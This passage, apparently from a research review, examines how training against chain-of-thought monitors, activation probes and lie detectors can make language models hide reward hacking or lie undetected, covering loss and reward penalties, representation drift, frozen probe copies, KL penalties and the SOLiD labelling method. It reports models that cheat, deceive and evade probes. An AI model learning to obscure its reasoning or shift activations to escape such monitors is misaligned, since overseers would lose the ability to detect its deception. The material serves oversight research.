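Models also differ in how well they can control what they write while reasoning. OpenAI tested whether models could follow instructions about their chains of thought, and they mostly could not. Larger models did somewhat better, while more post-training and longer thinking reduced control. OpenAI takes the low scores as good news for monitoring. Cheng reports that Gemini models generally have more of this control than OpenAI's, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro has the most of any current model. This fits the pattern of the accidents only loosely, because a training penalty can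 change the reasoning of a model that cannot follow such instructions, by making some passages more probable than others.

### Spillover from training on outputs

Jacob Drori and colleagues found in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (November 2025) that the simplest way to protect written reasoning, letting graders see only the final output, does not always work. They identified two ways a penalty on outputs can also affect reasoning that no grader has read.

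The first route is generalisation. The same weights produce the reasoning and the output, so a model that learns to write harmless-looking outputs may start to write harmless-looking reasoning too.

The second follows from the mathematics of reinforcement learning. For a prompt $x$, the model first writes its reasoning $z$ and then an output $y$ that depends on it. The logarithm of the probability of the whole response is a sum of one term for the reasoning and one for the output. If the reward $R$ depends only on $y$, the gradient of the average reward is

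$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(z|x) + R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y|x,z)\big].$$

In the first term, the reward for the output multiplies the gradient for the reasoning, so reasoning that tends to come before high-reward outputs becomes more probable, whether or not it contributed to them.

A grader that reads only a model's outputs can still make the model less likely to mention a shortcut in its chain of thought. Suppose half of the chains of thought mention the shortcut. The output mentions it 80% of the time when the chain of thought does, and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If the grader subtracts 1 from each response whose output mentions the shortcut, responses that mention it in the chain of thought score −0.8 on average, and the rest score −0.2. An algorithm such as GRPO compares each response with the average, here about −0.5, so it makes chains of thought that mention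 the shortcut rarer.

Drori and colleagues tried a remedy for each route. To block generalisation, they used two models with separate weights, one to write the reasoning and one to write the output. To block the second route, they applied the output penalty only to the output tokens, which removes it from the first term of the gradient. These measures gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training.

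*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) compared OpenAI models at different stages of training and found that reinforcement learning at the frontier scale of the time did not materially reduce monitorability. This is compatible with the spillover in the example, because this kind of spillover needs a penalty on something that an honest chain of thought would also reveal, and a reward for correct answers usually contains no such penalty.

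This complicates any plan to reserve a check for evaluation. A rule that the grader must not see the reasoning is easy to write, but the accidents show that it is harder to follow. Even a company that follows it may still be training the reasoning indirectly.

### Does the result carry over to activations?

Behaviour that earns reward will keep earning it if the monitor misses it, whether the monitor reads the model's written reasoning or its activations. Korbak and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning on outcomes shapes both in much the same way, indirectly, as means to a rewarded answer, and without a correct version of either to copy.

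OpenAI's result also weakens the argument that a sufficiently accurate probe is safe to train on. Before the penalty was applied, GPT-4o with access to the reasoning caught 95% of hacks, a higher rate than many probes reach at a usable threshold. It can also interpret a passage in context, which a linear probe cannot do. It still failed once the model had been trained against it for long enough, so a high AUC before training is little reassurance that a probe would keep working.

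The analogy is weaker when it comes to what evidence remains after a monitor fails. A text monitor can fail because it doesn't recognise the form in which the incriminating content is written, and a better monitor may still detect it. But the model may also work out the hack inside its layers and write nothing about it. In that case every text monitor fails, however capable, because the text contains no evidence of the hack.

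Computation cannot leave the activations the way it can leave written reasoning, since activations are the numbers the model computes with. If training defeats one probe, researchers can fit new ones to the changed model, at other layers or on other data, and some of them may detect the property again. Researchers can also fit a set of probes beforehand and keep them out of training. These options are an advantage over monitoring text, but they aren't guaranteed to work, because the information may remain in a form that no simple probe can read.

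A developer also risks more by penalising the chain of thought than by penalising a probe, which is a reason for more caution with text. People use the chain of thought to debug models and investigate incidents as well as to catch cheating. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) calls monitoring it potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. A penalty that spoils one probe takes away less, because nobody could read activations directly anyway. This reasoning assumes that penalising a probe doesn't affect the text, but a penalty on any part of a response can change which responses the model writes.

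Developers can lose written reasoning as a way to monitor models even if they never grade it. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's finding that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models. Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique that allows some reasoning outside the usual written sequence, according to press reports collected in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). It is not clear whether the technique caused the decline. But it loosens the constraint that Korbak and colleagues relied on, that long reasoning has to pass through text. The more reasoning happens inside the model, the more auditors will need probes that still work.

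Fitting a new probe requires labelled examples, which is easy to overlook when comparing probes with text. Labelling would have been fairly simple in OpenAI's coding tasks, because a program that stops before its tests have run can be recognised from the code. But researchers can't label a lie that no one has noticed. They would have to fit the new probe on lies they can verify, such as ones they instructed the model to tell, and hope that it also detects the others.

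## How does the way a probe enters training change what the model learns?

Training can lower a model's score on a probe by changing the text the model writes or by changing the activations with which it processes the same text. The new text may be more honest, but if the model tells the same lie with different activations, its behaviour hasn't improved and the probe has become less reliable. Which change training favours depends on whether the developer puts the score in the loss, the reward or the labels of preference data.

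In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) separated changes in the model's activations from changes in its text by running the probe twice on the same response, once on the trained model's activations and once on the original model's. If a bad response scores 0.2 on the trained model and 0.8 on the original, the activations have shifted, and the difference of −0.6 is the representation drift. If it scores 0.2 on both, the probe would have missed that text even before training. Wong and colleagues worry more about shifted activations, because other interpretability tools may then fail without any sign in the responses.

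### A penalty in the loss

With a loss penalty, the model trains on

$$L = L_{\mathrm{task}} + \lambda\, p(h), \qquad p(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b).$$

The gradient of the penalty with respect to the activations is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\, \lambda\, p(h) = \lambda\, p(1-p)\, w,$$

so each training step pushes the activations directly against $w$, the direction that the probe reads.

Suppose a toy model has two activations, $h = (1.5, -1)$, and a probe has $w = (2, 1)$ and $b = 0$. Then $w \cdot h = 2$ and the probe score is 0.88. With $\lambda = 1$, the gradient is about $(0.21, 0.105)$. Subtracting 5 times the gradient, an unrealistically large step that makes the example easy to follow, moves the activations to $(0.45, -1.525)$. The score falls to 0.35, so the probe no longer flags the response if its threshold is 0.5.

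Suppose the later layers of this model produce a lie whenever $v \cdot h$ is positive, with $v = (1, -2)$. The step leaves $v \cdot h$ unchanged at 3.5 because $v$ and $w$ are at right angles, so the model still lies even though the score has fallen by more than half.

Real training adjusts weights rather than activations, and the chain rule carries the penalty's gradient back to those weights. But a real activation vector has thousands of numbers, which leaves many more directions at right angles to $w$. Even if the direction the model uses overlaps with $w$, later layers can adjust to compensate. The penalty is most likely to change behaviour if the model uses the direction the probe reads, and a probe's accuracy doesn't establish that it does.

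The task loss may also work against a change in behaviour. Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned their model on toxic comments to test whether a developer could train on unfiltered text without making a model more toxic. The task loss rewarded reproducing the comments, while the penalty discouraged activations that looked toxic. A shift like the one in the toy model satisfies both the task loss and the penalty.

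The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at a score of 0.99, so the responses the probe flags most confidently get the weakest push. A developer can avoid this by instead penalising $-\log(1-p)$, whose gradient is $p\,w$.

### A penalty in the reward

With a reward penalty, the model earns $r = r_{\mathrm{task}} - \lambda\, p(h)$. Write $h_\theta(x,y)$ for the activations of a model with weights $\theta$ as it processes prompt $x$ and response $y$. The average reward is then

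$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\,\big[r_{\mathrm{task}}(y) - \lambda\, p(h_\theta(x,y))\big].$$

The weights appear twice, in the probability of each response and in the activations that the probe reads. The product rule, together with the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, gives

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[r\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla p(h_\theta(x,y))\big].$$

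The first term makes some texts more likely and others less likely. The second term is the gradient of the loss penalty, averaged over the model's own responses.

Standard methods, including GRPO, leave out the second term. They compute the reward after the response is finished and treat it as a constant. The omission doesn't matter when the reward comes from software tests, because the test results for a given program don't depend on the model's weights. When the reward comes from a probe on the model being trained, the algorithm follows only part of the true gradient, leaving out the part that requires differentiating through the probe. *The Obfuscation Atlas* proves this.

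A commenter on the post *No, detached linear probes won't save us* uses a rotation to show how putting a probe score in the reward differs from putting it in the loss. Multiplying every weight matrix that reads from the residual stream by a rotation matrix $A$, and every one that writes to it by the inverse of $A$, changes the directions of the features in the residual stream but not the probability the model gives any text. Since $\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$ does not change along such a rotation, its gradient has no component in that direction. The reward update therefore has none either, whatever the probe score, whereas the gradient of a loss penalty generally does.

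So a reward penalty puts pressure on which texts the model writes. Its activations change too, but as a side effect.

### Why the missing gradient is no guarantee

Suppose a model answers one prompt three times, and each answer passes the task and earns a reward of 1. The first answer is a lie with a probe score of 0.9, the second is a lie with a score of 0.1, and the third is honest, also with a score of 0.1. Subtracting the probe scores with $\lambda = 1$ gives rewards of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. GRPO converts these to advantages of −1.41, +0.71 and +0.71, so training reinforces the undetected lie as strongly as the honest answer.

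The main objection in *No, detached linear probes won't save us* is that moving the probe from the loss to the reward slows its exploitation but doesn't prevent it, because reinforcement learning exists to optimise things that have no usable gradient. The post imagines an unrealistically good probe, with which only one response in 10,000 is an undetected lie, and argues that even this is not rare enough. For example, in their coding experiments, Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for 400 steps with 256 responses at each step. That is 102,400 responses, so a one-in-10,000 event would happen about ten times even if training never made it more common.

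Training also doesn't have to find an evasive response all at once. In a footnote to *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, Byrnes points out that a plan partway to undetected deception may already earn somewhat more reward, and training can then move gradually towards the full version.

Commenters on the post argued that reward training optimises the policy, meaning the probabilities the model assigns to texts, and affects internal representations only indirectly. The post's author replied that the representations are part of the policy, since they produce each token and then respond to it.

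The rotation example shows that, without a gradient through the probe, training puts no pressure on the model towards weight changes that leave every text's probability the same. But few weight changes in an ordinary training run are like this. An update that makes a response more probable usually also changes how the model processes it. When the reward includes the probe's score, training favours responses whose activations scored low, so over hundreds of steps the activations could shift in a direction that lowers the score, even with no gradient through the probe.

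In the coding experiments of Wong and colleagues, models trained with a reward penalty first learned to cheat in ways that the probe had misjudged from the start. Their representations drifted later, once cheating was already the dominant behaviour. Evaluating only the final model would not have revealed this order. The result contradicts *The Obfuscation Atlas*, in which activations drifted during reinforcement learning even without a probe penalty, and adding a reward penalty did not increase the drift. Experiments with reward penalties have produced both honest and evasive models, depending on the strength of the probe penalty and of the KL penalty.

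Wong and colleagues also varied how the score entered the reward. They measured each penalty's average size relative to the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps, before any cheating had emerged. Larger penalties correlated with less cheating (−0.65) and, much more weakly, with more representation drift (magnitude 0.24). Small or infrequent penalties did not stop the cheating, which still increased the total reward even when the model did not evade the probe. When the penalty was proportional to the score and weighted at twice the reward for a correct answer, the model ended up giving mostly wrong answers in 40% of runs.

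A gentler option, which Wong and colleagues call screening, is to drop flagged responses from training. Dropped responses don't affect the update, so training neither reinforces them nor pushes the model away from them. In the probe runs, screening eliminated representation drift, but models still learned to cheat in ways that the probe misclassified.

A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* guesses that a reward penalty is worse than a loss penalty in one respect, because evasion learned through it would carry over to more probes. This is plausible, since moving activations against one $w$ may leave a probe with a different $w$ almost unaffected, while a text that misleads one lie detector could easily mislead another. Nanda replied that nobody knows yet how easily either penalty breaks a probe.

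### Probe scores as preference labels

The probe has the least contact with the model when it only decides which of two responses counts as better. If $m$ stands for the expression inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, the gradient of that loss is

$$-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y^+|x) - \nabla \log \pi(y^-|x)\big].$$

The factor applied to each pair does not include the probe score. At the start of training $m$ is zero, so the factor is $\beta/2$ for every pair, whether the probe scored the two responses 0.95 and 0.05 or 0.51 and 0.49.

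The probe also passes on far less information this way than through a loss penalty. Wehner and Fritz had five replies for each prompt, which allows 20 ways to pick a preferred and a rejected one. Each prompt therefore conveys at most about 4.3 bits, or roughly 30,000 bits over the 7,000 prompts in their training set.

In this set-up, the probe labels the data using the model's activations from before training, so training cannot change the labels, but the probe's mistakes remain in the data. If its AUC is 0.95, it labels the lie as better in about one in twenty pairs of a lie and an honest answer. Scattered errors do limited harm when the other pairs outweigh them, but if the errors all concern one kind of lie, training teaches the model to tell it.

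If the developer instead runs GRPO against a reward model trained on the labels, the model can produce undetected lies unlike any in the labelled pairs, and the reward model may well score them highly. Cundy and Gleave used a lie detector to help label preference data, and got honest models in some set-ups and models that evaded the detector in others.

Wehner and Fritz suspect that preference training with DPO gives the model an incentive to keep the distinction that the probe reads, because DPO has to separate responses that the probe scored differently. They suggest that a penalty in the loss instead lets the model evade the probe directly. Their explanation for DPO is a hypothesis based on noisy results from single runs. The DPO loss contains no activations, so any incentive to keep the distinction would have to come indirectly, through the text.

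### Frozen or retrained probes

Ordinary reinforcement learning changes a model's activations even when no probe is involved, so a frozen probe becomes outdated. The obvious remedy is to fit a new probe regularly, say every 100 steps.

Nanda is more worried about regularly retraining the probe than about training on a frozen one. A penalty with a frozen probe pushes against one direction, $w$. If the model's activations still separate lies from honest answers in some other direction, a researcher can fit a new probe after training and find it. With regular retraining, each new probe finds whatever direction still works, and the penalty then pushes against that one as well. Carried far enough, this could produce a model whose activations no simple probe can read. Nanda concedes that retraining probably also makes the method more effective, which makes the choice hard.

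Wehner and Fritz offer a little evidence that new probes still work after a model is trained against frozen ones. They fine-tuned a small model with a loss penalty from one or ten frozen toxicity probes. Those probes then had an AUC between 0.942 and 0.958, compared with 0.974 after ordinary fine-tuning. New probes fitted to the penalised models reached 0.957 to 0.973, about the same as the 0.958 for ordinary fine-tuning. These results may not hold for larger models or for deception, which is harder to label than toxicity.

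A commenter on Nanda's essay challenged the reasoning by listing three possible outcomes of adding a probe to the loss: the model really improves, its activations shift in a way that a new probe can still read, or they shift so that no new probe works. Developers who use a frozen probe already accept some risk of the third outcome, and the commenter asked why that risk should be higher after the second has happened. A model whose activations shifted in a readable way once would probably do so again, so training against a probe a second time looks no riskier than the first.

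Nanda replied that repeating the cycle puts much more pressure on probeability and will eventually destroy it. He can be right even if the commenter is right about each round, because the risk accumulates. If each retraining carries an independent 5% risk of z, a run with 20 retrainings has a 64% chance of reaching z.

The same commenter proposed going further and letting gradients pass through the fitting of the probe. Training would then account for how the probe moves when the activations move, so the model would gain nothing by merely shifting them. The commenter acknowledges that this could still fail if the model encoded the distinction in a nonlinear form that a linear probe cannot read.

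These worries mostly concern loss penalties. *Training on probes research ideas*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that retraining the probe might be good with reinforcement learning, because it would connect the probe to new concepts as the model learns them. This argument relies on reinforcement learning lacking the gradient term that a loss penalty has. If a reward penalty can shift activations anyway, as in the experiments of Wong and colleagues, retraining would also put some pressure on probeability under reinforcement learning, though probably less.

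### Scoring with a frozen copy of the model

Freezing a probe fixes its weights, but the activations it reads still come from a model that is changing. To keep both fixed, a developer can save a copy of the original model, have the copy read each response, and apply the probe to the copy's activations. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) did this when using probes as rewards for correcting invented claims. The score becomes $p(h_0(x,y))$, where $h_0$ gives the copy's activations. This score depends on the trained model's weights only through the text $y$, so the second term of the policy gradient is zero and the standard update is exact.

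The copy prevents any shift in the trained model's activations from affecting its reward, even a shift that arises as a side effect. Goodfire's article on this work, *Features as Rewards*, credits the copy with stopping gradients from flowing through the probes, so that the model learns to write text that scores well rather than to produce activations that do. But standard reinforcement learning would have left out that gradient even without the copy.

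The copy does not protect against text that the original model misreads. This was the first kind of evasion to appear in Wong and colleagues' coding runs, so a copy would not have prevented it. Prasad and colleagues added a safeguard by multiplying the probe score by separate scores for legibility and staying on topic. A reply with a probe score of 0.9 and a legibility score of 0.1 then earns at most 0.09.

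A probe on a copy of the original model also loses part of the advantage of measuring internals. The copy reads only what the trained model wrote, so the probe is in effect a text grader built from activations. If the trained model lies about a fact it learned during training, the copy may not represent the truth at all. The probe also can't detect an intention that leaves no trace in the text.

A commenter on Nanda's essay pointed out that a reward model with a linear output is basically a probe on the last layer of the residual stream, and that developers have trained against such reward models without any obvious damage to interpretability. But a reward model normally reads its own activations, not those of the model being trained. The precedent therefore supports scoring with a separate copy, but provides little evidence about probes on the trained model itself.

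Holding two models in memory doubles the number of parameters. Developers who use a KL penalty often run the original model on every response anyway, so the probe can read its activations with little extra computation. Without a copy of the original model, they have to apply the probe while the model writes or run the finished text through the model again. Nanda expects frontier companies to find this annoying enough to want a significant gain in return. One commenter estimated that the work would take a few days at most.

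### What the KL penalty holds in place

A KL penalty makes rare responses harder to reach. If training ran until it could improve no further, the model would satisfy

$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)\, \exp\!\big(R(y)/\beta\big),$$

a standard result for the objective with a KL penalty. Suppose the reference model gives an honest answer one time in ten, for a reward of 0.5, and an undetected lie one time in 10,000, for a reward of 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the trained model would tell one undetected lie for about every 370 honest answers. With $\beta = 0.1$ it would tell one for about every seven, and with $\beta = 0.05$ the lies would outnumber the honest answers by 22 to one.

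The same formula makes rare good behaviour as hard to learn as rare lies. If the reference model finds an honest solution only once in 10,000 attempts, a developer who sets $\beta$ high enough to keep out rare lies may also keep the model from learning that solution.

A stronger probe penalty helps only if the probe still gives lies higher scores than honest answers. If the lie in this example scores 0.2 and the honest answer 0.05, then $\lambda = 4$ reduces the lie's reward to 0.2 and the honest answer's to 0.3, so the honest answer gets the higher reward. If the developer instead applies a fixed penalty only to answers that score above a threshold of 0.5, neither answer reaches the threshold and no value of $\lambda$ changes their rewards.

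The KL penalty compares the probabilities of texts, not activations, so it does not address the main weakness of a loss penalty. In the two-number example, the model's output was the same before and after the step, so the KL penalty would have been zero.

### When a good alternative is easy to learn

Training with any penalty can teach a model to evade it, but Nanda observes that gradient descent generally finds the solution that is easiest to learn. If a model can do well on a task only by evading the probe, the probe has to be very robust. If the model can also do well by behaving as the developer wants, the probe only has to make evasion harder to learn than good behaviour, which is a much easier requirement to meet.

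Suppose a model trained with GRPO writes 16 responses to a prompt, and only one, an undetected hack, earns the reward. GRPO converts that reward to +3.9. If eight honest responses also earn the reward, each of the nine rewarded responses, including the hack, gets only +0.9. The hack is therefore reinforced about four times as strongly when no honest response succeeds.

Goodfire follows a similar principle, which it calls "not fighting gradient descent". Prasad and colleagues attribute their success in reducing invented claims to the desired behaviour being easier to learn than evading the probe, though they accept that more optimisation might reverse this. By contrast, some experiments make the probe score the main part of the reward, and Wong and colleagues cite one in which the model's activations shifted to evade the probe.

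Wong and colleagues' coding environment offers a test of this argument, because they varied the difficulty of its tasks. When the model could initially solve 20% of the problems, every run without a monitor ended in reward hacking. On an easier set, where it could initially solve 49%, hacking emerged in 60% of such runs and began about 70 steps later on average. Easier problems also reduced hacking in runs with a probe penalty. To check whether easier problems only delayed hacking, they extended the runs on the easier set from 400 to 800 steps, and the rate of hacking on test problems barely changed.

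## Does a lie detector in the labelling step make models honest?

A lie detector that only helps to label preference data puts less direct pressure on a model than one in the loss or the reward, because the detector's score is not part of the training objective. This does not necessarily make the model more honest. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI tested this in May 2025. Two of their models were trained with the same probe, data and algorithm, and differed only in the threshold for flagging lies. One lied in 8% of its answers and the other in 93%.

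### The SOLiD procedure

Cundy and Gleave call their method SOLiD, for "scalable oversight via lie detectors". It addresses a cost problem. Experts can find a model's lies if they look hard enough, but the FAR.AI talk *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* puts the price of closely checking a single coding assistant's transcript at up to thousands of dollars. Cheap labellers miss plausible lies, and a model trained on their preferences learns to tell more of them. SOLiD reserves the experts for the answers that a lie detector flags:

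1. Experts label a small set of responses as truthful or deceptive, and the developer fits a probe to the original model's activations on those responses.
2. The probe scores every response in a much larger set that nobody has labelled.
3. An expert rates each response that scores above the threshold, and a cheap labeller rates the others.
4. The ratings determine which response in each pair counts as preferred and which as rejected.
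5. The developer fine-tunes the model on the preferred responses. After that, the developer either applies DPO to the pairs or trains a reward model on them and runs GRPO against it.

To test this, Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 synthetic conversations. Each contains background facts, a user's question and two replies, one truthful and one that contradicts the facts. In one conversation, a farm's new irrigation units have improved efficiency by 10%, far less than the 40% their manufacturer promised. The truthful reply reports the 10%, and the deceptive reply claims almost 50%.

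They used 5% of the conversations to fit the detector, a logistic regression, and to set its threshold. They kept another 5% for evaluation and used the remaining 58,500 for preference training. Most experiments used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and some used versions with 1 and 3 billion. GPT-4o judged whether the trained models' answers were deceptive.

### What the labels reward

No human labellers took part. Cundy and Gleave simulated them by giving each response a reward: 2 for a lie that the detector missed, 1 for the truth, and −1 for a lie that it caught. The cheap labeller therefore likes a good lie better than the truth, and the expert strongly dislikes a lie. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, converts the rewards into the probability that the lie becomes the preferred response:

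$$P(\text{lie preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}}{e^{R_{\text{lie}}} + e^{R_{\text{truth}}}} = \sigma(R_{\text{lie}} - R_{\text{truth}}).$$

An undetected lie scores one point more than the truth, so it wins $\sigma(1)$, or 73%, of its comparisons. A detected lie scores two points less than the truth and should win $\sigma(-2)$, or about 12%. Cundy and Gleave give 5% for the detected lie, but FAR.AI's post about the work, *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), says the truth beats a detected lie 88% of the time, which matches the formula. The 5% may be a slip, since the formula gives that figure for a detected lie against an undetected one, a pair that never occurs in DolusChat.

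Does lying pay under these rewards? Suppose a model lies without adapting its lies to the detector. The detector catches a share of them equal to its TPR, so the average lie earns

$$-1 \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + 2\,(1 - \mathrm{TPR}) = 2 - 3\,\mathrm{TPR}.$$

A truthful response gets a reward of 1, so lying has a higher average reward only if the TPR is below one third. An appendix to the paper gives the same average for lying, but the break-even point is this report's own calculation. The trained model doesn't receive these rewards directly, because it learns from choices between responses. A reward model that could not distinguish detected from undetected lies would favour lies in general if they were preferred in more than half of their comparisons, which happens below a TPR of about 0.38.

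A model that tells only lies the detector misses gets a reward of 2 for each one, so lying is the better strategy at any TPR below 1. When the TPR is between 0.38 and 1, the result depends on whether the model can learn during training which lies the detector misses.

### Search made the difference

With GRPO, the models found lies that the detector missed. When the detector's true positive rate (TPR) was below about 0.7, they lied in more than 85% of their answers, even though lying that isn't adapted to the detector stops earning more reward than honesty at roughly half that TPR. When the TPR was above 0.8, they lied in less than 25% of their answers. The models wrote eight answers to each prompt during training, so GRPO could make undetected lies common even if they appeared only occasionally at first.

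At low TPRs, DPO models lied about half as often as GRPO models on average, and never in more than 65% of answers. At the TPRs that Cundy and Gleave consider realistic, they lied in less than 25% of answers. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Detector's TPR | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | – | 22% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
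| DPO | 82% | 15% |
| DPO | about 90% | under 10% |

The original model (first row) already lied in 22% of its answers, mostly where the lie was trivial or where, according to the background facts, somebody had compromised the assistant and was forcing it to lie. A deception rate of 8% is therefore a real improvement on the original model, but a rate just under 25% is not.

DPO seems to have learned roughly how often the labels favour lies, but little about which lies escape the detector. A model that lied exactly as often as the labels favour lies would lie in 73% of answers at a TPR of zero and 12% at a TPR of 100%, with the rate falling linearly in between. At a TPR of 82%, it would lie in 23% of answers, whereas Cundy and Gleave measured 15%. They observe that DPO follows such a linear trend much more closely than GRPO, which jumps from mostly honest to mostly deceptive over a narrow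 range of TPRs.

### Why a sensitive detector produced honest models

Undetected lies get the highest reward at every TPR below 100%, so it isn't obvious why GRPO stopped finding them when the TPR was high. Cundy and Gleave mainly attribute this to a shortage of examples. Each of the 58,500 training conversations contains one lie. A detector with a TPR of 60% misses about 23,400 of them, one with a TPR of 90% misses 5,850, and one with a TPR of 99% misses 585. With so few examples, the reward model may never learn to recognize undetected lies, in which case its rewards cannot train the policy to produce them.

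A second experiment supports this. To simulate a more capable reward model, Cundy and Gleave trained one on the numerical rewards themselves, which contain much more information than choices between pairs. The detector then needed a higher TPR to produce honest models. Yet the shortage doesn't explain everything. This reward model recognised about 55% of undetected lies when the detector's TPR was 70%, and about 35% when it was 88%. Over the same range, the policy's deception rate fell from about 90% to about 25%, which seems too large a drop for such a modest change in recognition to explain. GRPO may compound small advantages over many updates, so that a slightly better reward model can determine whether the policy becomes honest or deceptive, but nobody has tested this.

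A stronger KL penalty also reduced deception, but mainly with weaker detectors. At a TPR of about 68%, raising the coefficient $\beta$ from 0 to 0.5 reduced the deception rate from a peak of 95% to as little as 25%. At a TPR of about 91%, the effect was much smaller, and with DPO there was no significant effect. With a very weak penalty, GRPO models gave repetitive, formulaic answers, nearly all of them undetected lies.

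The formula for the optimum under a KL penalty helps separate these two causes of honesty. If the reward model scored an undetected lie one point above the truth, training to the optimum would multiply the odds of that lie, relative to the truth, by $e^{1/\beta}$. This factor is about 7 at $\beta = 0.5$. At 0.1, the value in most of the experiments, it is about 22,000, which would outweigh almost any initial preference for honesty. This estimate is rough, because GRPO rescales the rewards and real training stops well before the optimum. Still, it suggests that the usual KL penalty was too weak to explain the honest models at high TPRs. They were honest because the reward model had not learned to score undetected lies above the truth, which is also how Cundy and Gleave interpret their results.

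That is a fragile reason for a model to be honest, because a reward model that needs fewer examples would learn the exception sooner. Cundy and Gleave expected larger models to need fewer examples.

### Was the detector still useful afterwards?

When the GRPO models lied, their lies almost always scored below the threshold used in training, so anyone who audited them with the same detector and threshold would have missed almost all of the lies.

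However, many of these lies scored well above honest answers, so a lower threshold could have caught them, though with more false positives. The scores probably stayed high because the labels record only whether a response crossed the threshold, so a lie that scores just below it gets the same reward as one that scores near zero. A reward penalty proportional to the score would keep pushing the score down.

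Cundy and Gleave make four recommendations to developers who put a lie detector in the labelling step:

- use a detector with a TPR above 90% on the relevant kind of data;
- train with an off-policy algorithm such as DPO;
- keep a strong KL penalty towards a reference model that is trusted and honest;
- monitor the result with a separate, held-out check, in case the model has adapted to the detector used for labelling.

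*Avoiding AI Deception* lists only the first three. The fourth is arguably the most important, because a developer who relies on the labelling detector alone cannot tell the 8% model from the 93% model by counting flags.

The first recommendation needs a qualification. A low enough threshold gives any detector a high TPR, but it also flags more responses, and under SOLiD an expert must rate each one. Half of all responses in the main experiments were lies, so even a good detector, with a TPR of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, would have sent experts 48,600 of the 120,000 responses. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that having experts rate the same number of randomly chosen responses would also have removed the incentive to lie.

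The detector has an advantage when lies are rarer. Suppose one response in ten is a lie. The experts check 3,000 responses to find 300 lies, enough to fit a detector with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. They then check another 15,000 responses that the detector flags. If they spent the same 18,000 ratings at random, the average lie would earn about 1.5, more than the truth. With the detector, the average lie earns −0.4. These figures assume the model does not adapt.

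Cundy and Gleave's set-up has other limits. They used a single dataset, DolusChat, and their simulated labellers followed a fixed rule. The dataset has no measure of how helpful an answer is, although judging helpfulness is the reason a company would employ cheap labellers. In a real pipeline, the reward would depend on many things besides honesty, and most pairs would not consist of one truth and one lie.

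### Do larger models evade more?

Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend across their three model sizes, and there were theoretical reasons to expect one in either direction. Lies are easier to detect in larger models' activations, but larger reward models should also learn more quickly which lies escape detection. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, including Cundy and Gleave, repeated the experiment in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), using five Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and six Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion.

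The team followed the same procedure up to the reinforcement learning, where they used CISPO, a variant of GRPO, and left out DPO. Because the same KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ lets models of different sizes drift by different amounts, they also adjusted $\beta$ continuously to hold the KL divergence near 0.15. Cundy and Gleave worried that AI companies may not tolerate a KL penalty strong enough to keep a model honest. The 0.15 target partly addresses this worry, since the final reinforcement learning run of Olmo 3, an open model, ended at a KL divergence of only 0.075.

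With a training threshold that gave a TPR of 99%, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The 14% comes from a single run. The downward trend was clear at TPRs of 80% and above, even without the largest model, but doubtful at lower TPRs. Among the Qwen models, the trend was statistically significant at TPRs of 90% and 99%.

In these figures, Hollinsworth and colleagues counted a lie as detected only if the probe scored it above 0.999, so that they could compare all models on the same scale. A lie that scored 0.9 therefore counts as undetected, though a lower threshold would flag it.

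The fall from 34% to 14% is encouraging, but the detector does not explain all of it. Before any training, the largest models gave deceptive answers less than 20% of the time, and the smallest about 80% of the time, partly because they made up facts. Because of the KL penalty, models that start out more honest tend to end up more honest.

To separate the causes, the team ran regressions with two explanatory variables: how often the model already told undetected lies before reinforcement learning, and how reliably the reward model scored undetected lies above honest answers. In most groups of runs, the two had effects of similar size. At TPRs up to 80%, larger reward models did score undetected lies above honest answers more reliably, as Cundy and Gleave had feared, but the larger starting models were also more honest, and this had a greater effect. These are correlations across runs, so they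 don't prove what caused the trend. If a future model started out less honest, the trend might not continue.

There is evidence that the detector also contributed. When its true positive rate was 90% or higher, the larger models showed less undetected deception after reinforcement learning than before it, even though the simulated cheap labellers still preferred lies.

The follow-up also shows that Cundy and Gleave's deception rates are probably too low. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave their GPT-4o judge stricter instructions, which counted misleading omissions as deception. On 200 answers from an 8-billion-parameter model trained with a TPR of 70%, the judge classed 57.5% as deceptive under the old instructions and 74% under the new ones. A person who didn't know which instructions had led to which verdict reviewed the 33 disputed answers and considered 28 of them deceptive. The disputed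 answers often played down a problem or changed the subject. The gap between the old and new instructions was widest for the model that had been trained under pressure to deceive.

### Training without the experts

Expert ratings are the most expensive part of SOLiD, even with a detector selecting the responses to rate. The SOLiD-Defer variant avoids these ratings during fine-tuning by giving every flagged response a reward of −1, whether or not it is a lie. Experts then label only the few thousand responses used to fit the detector.

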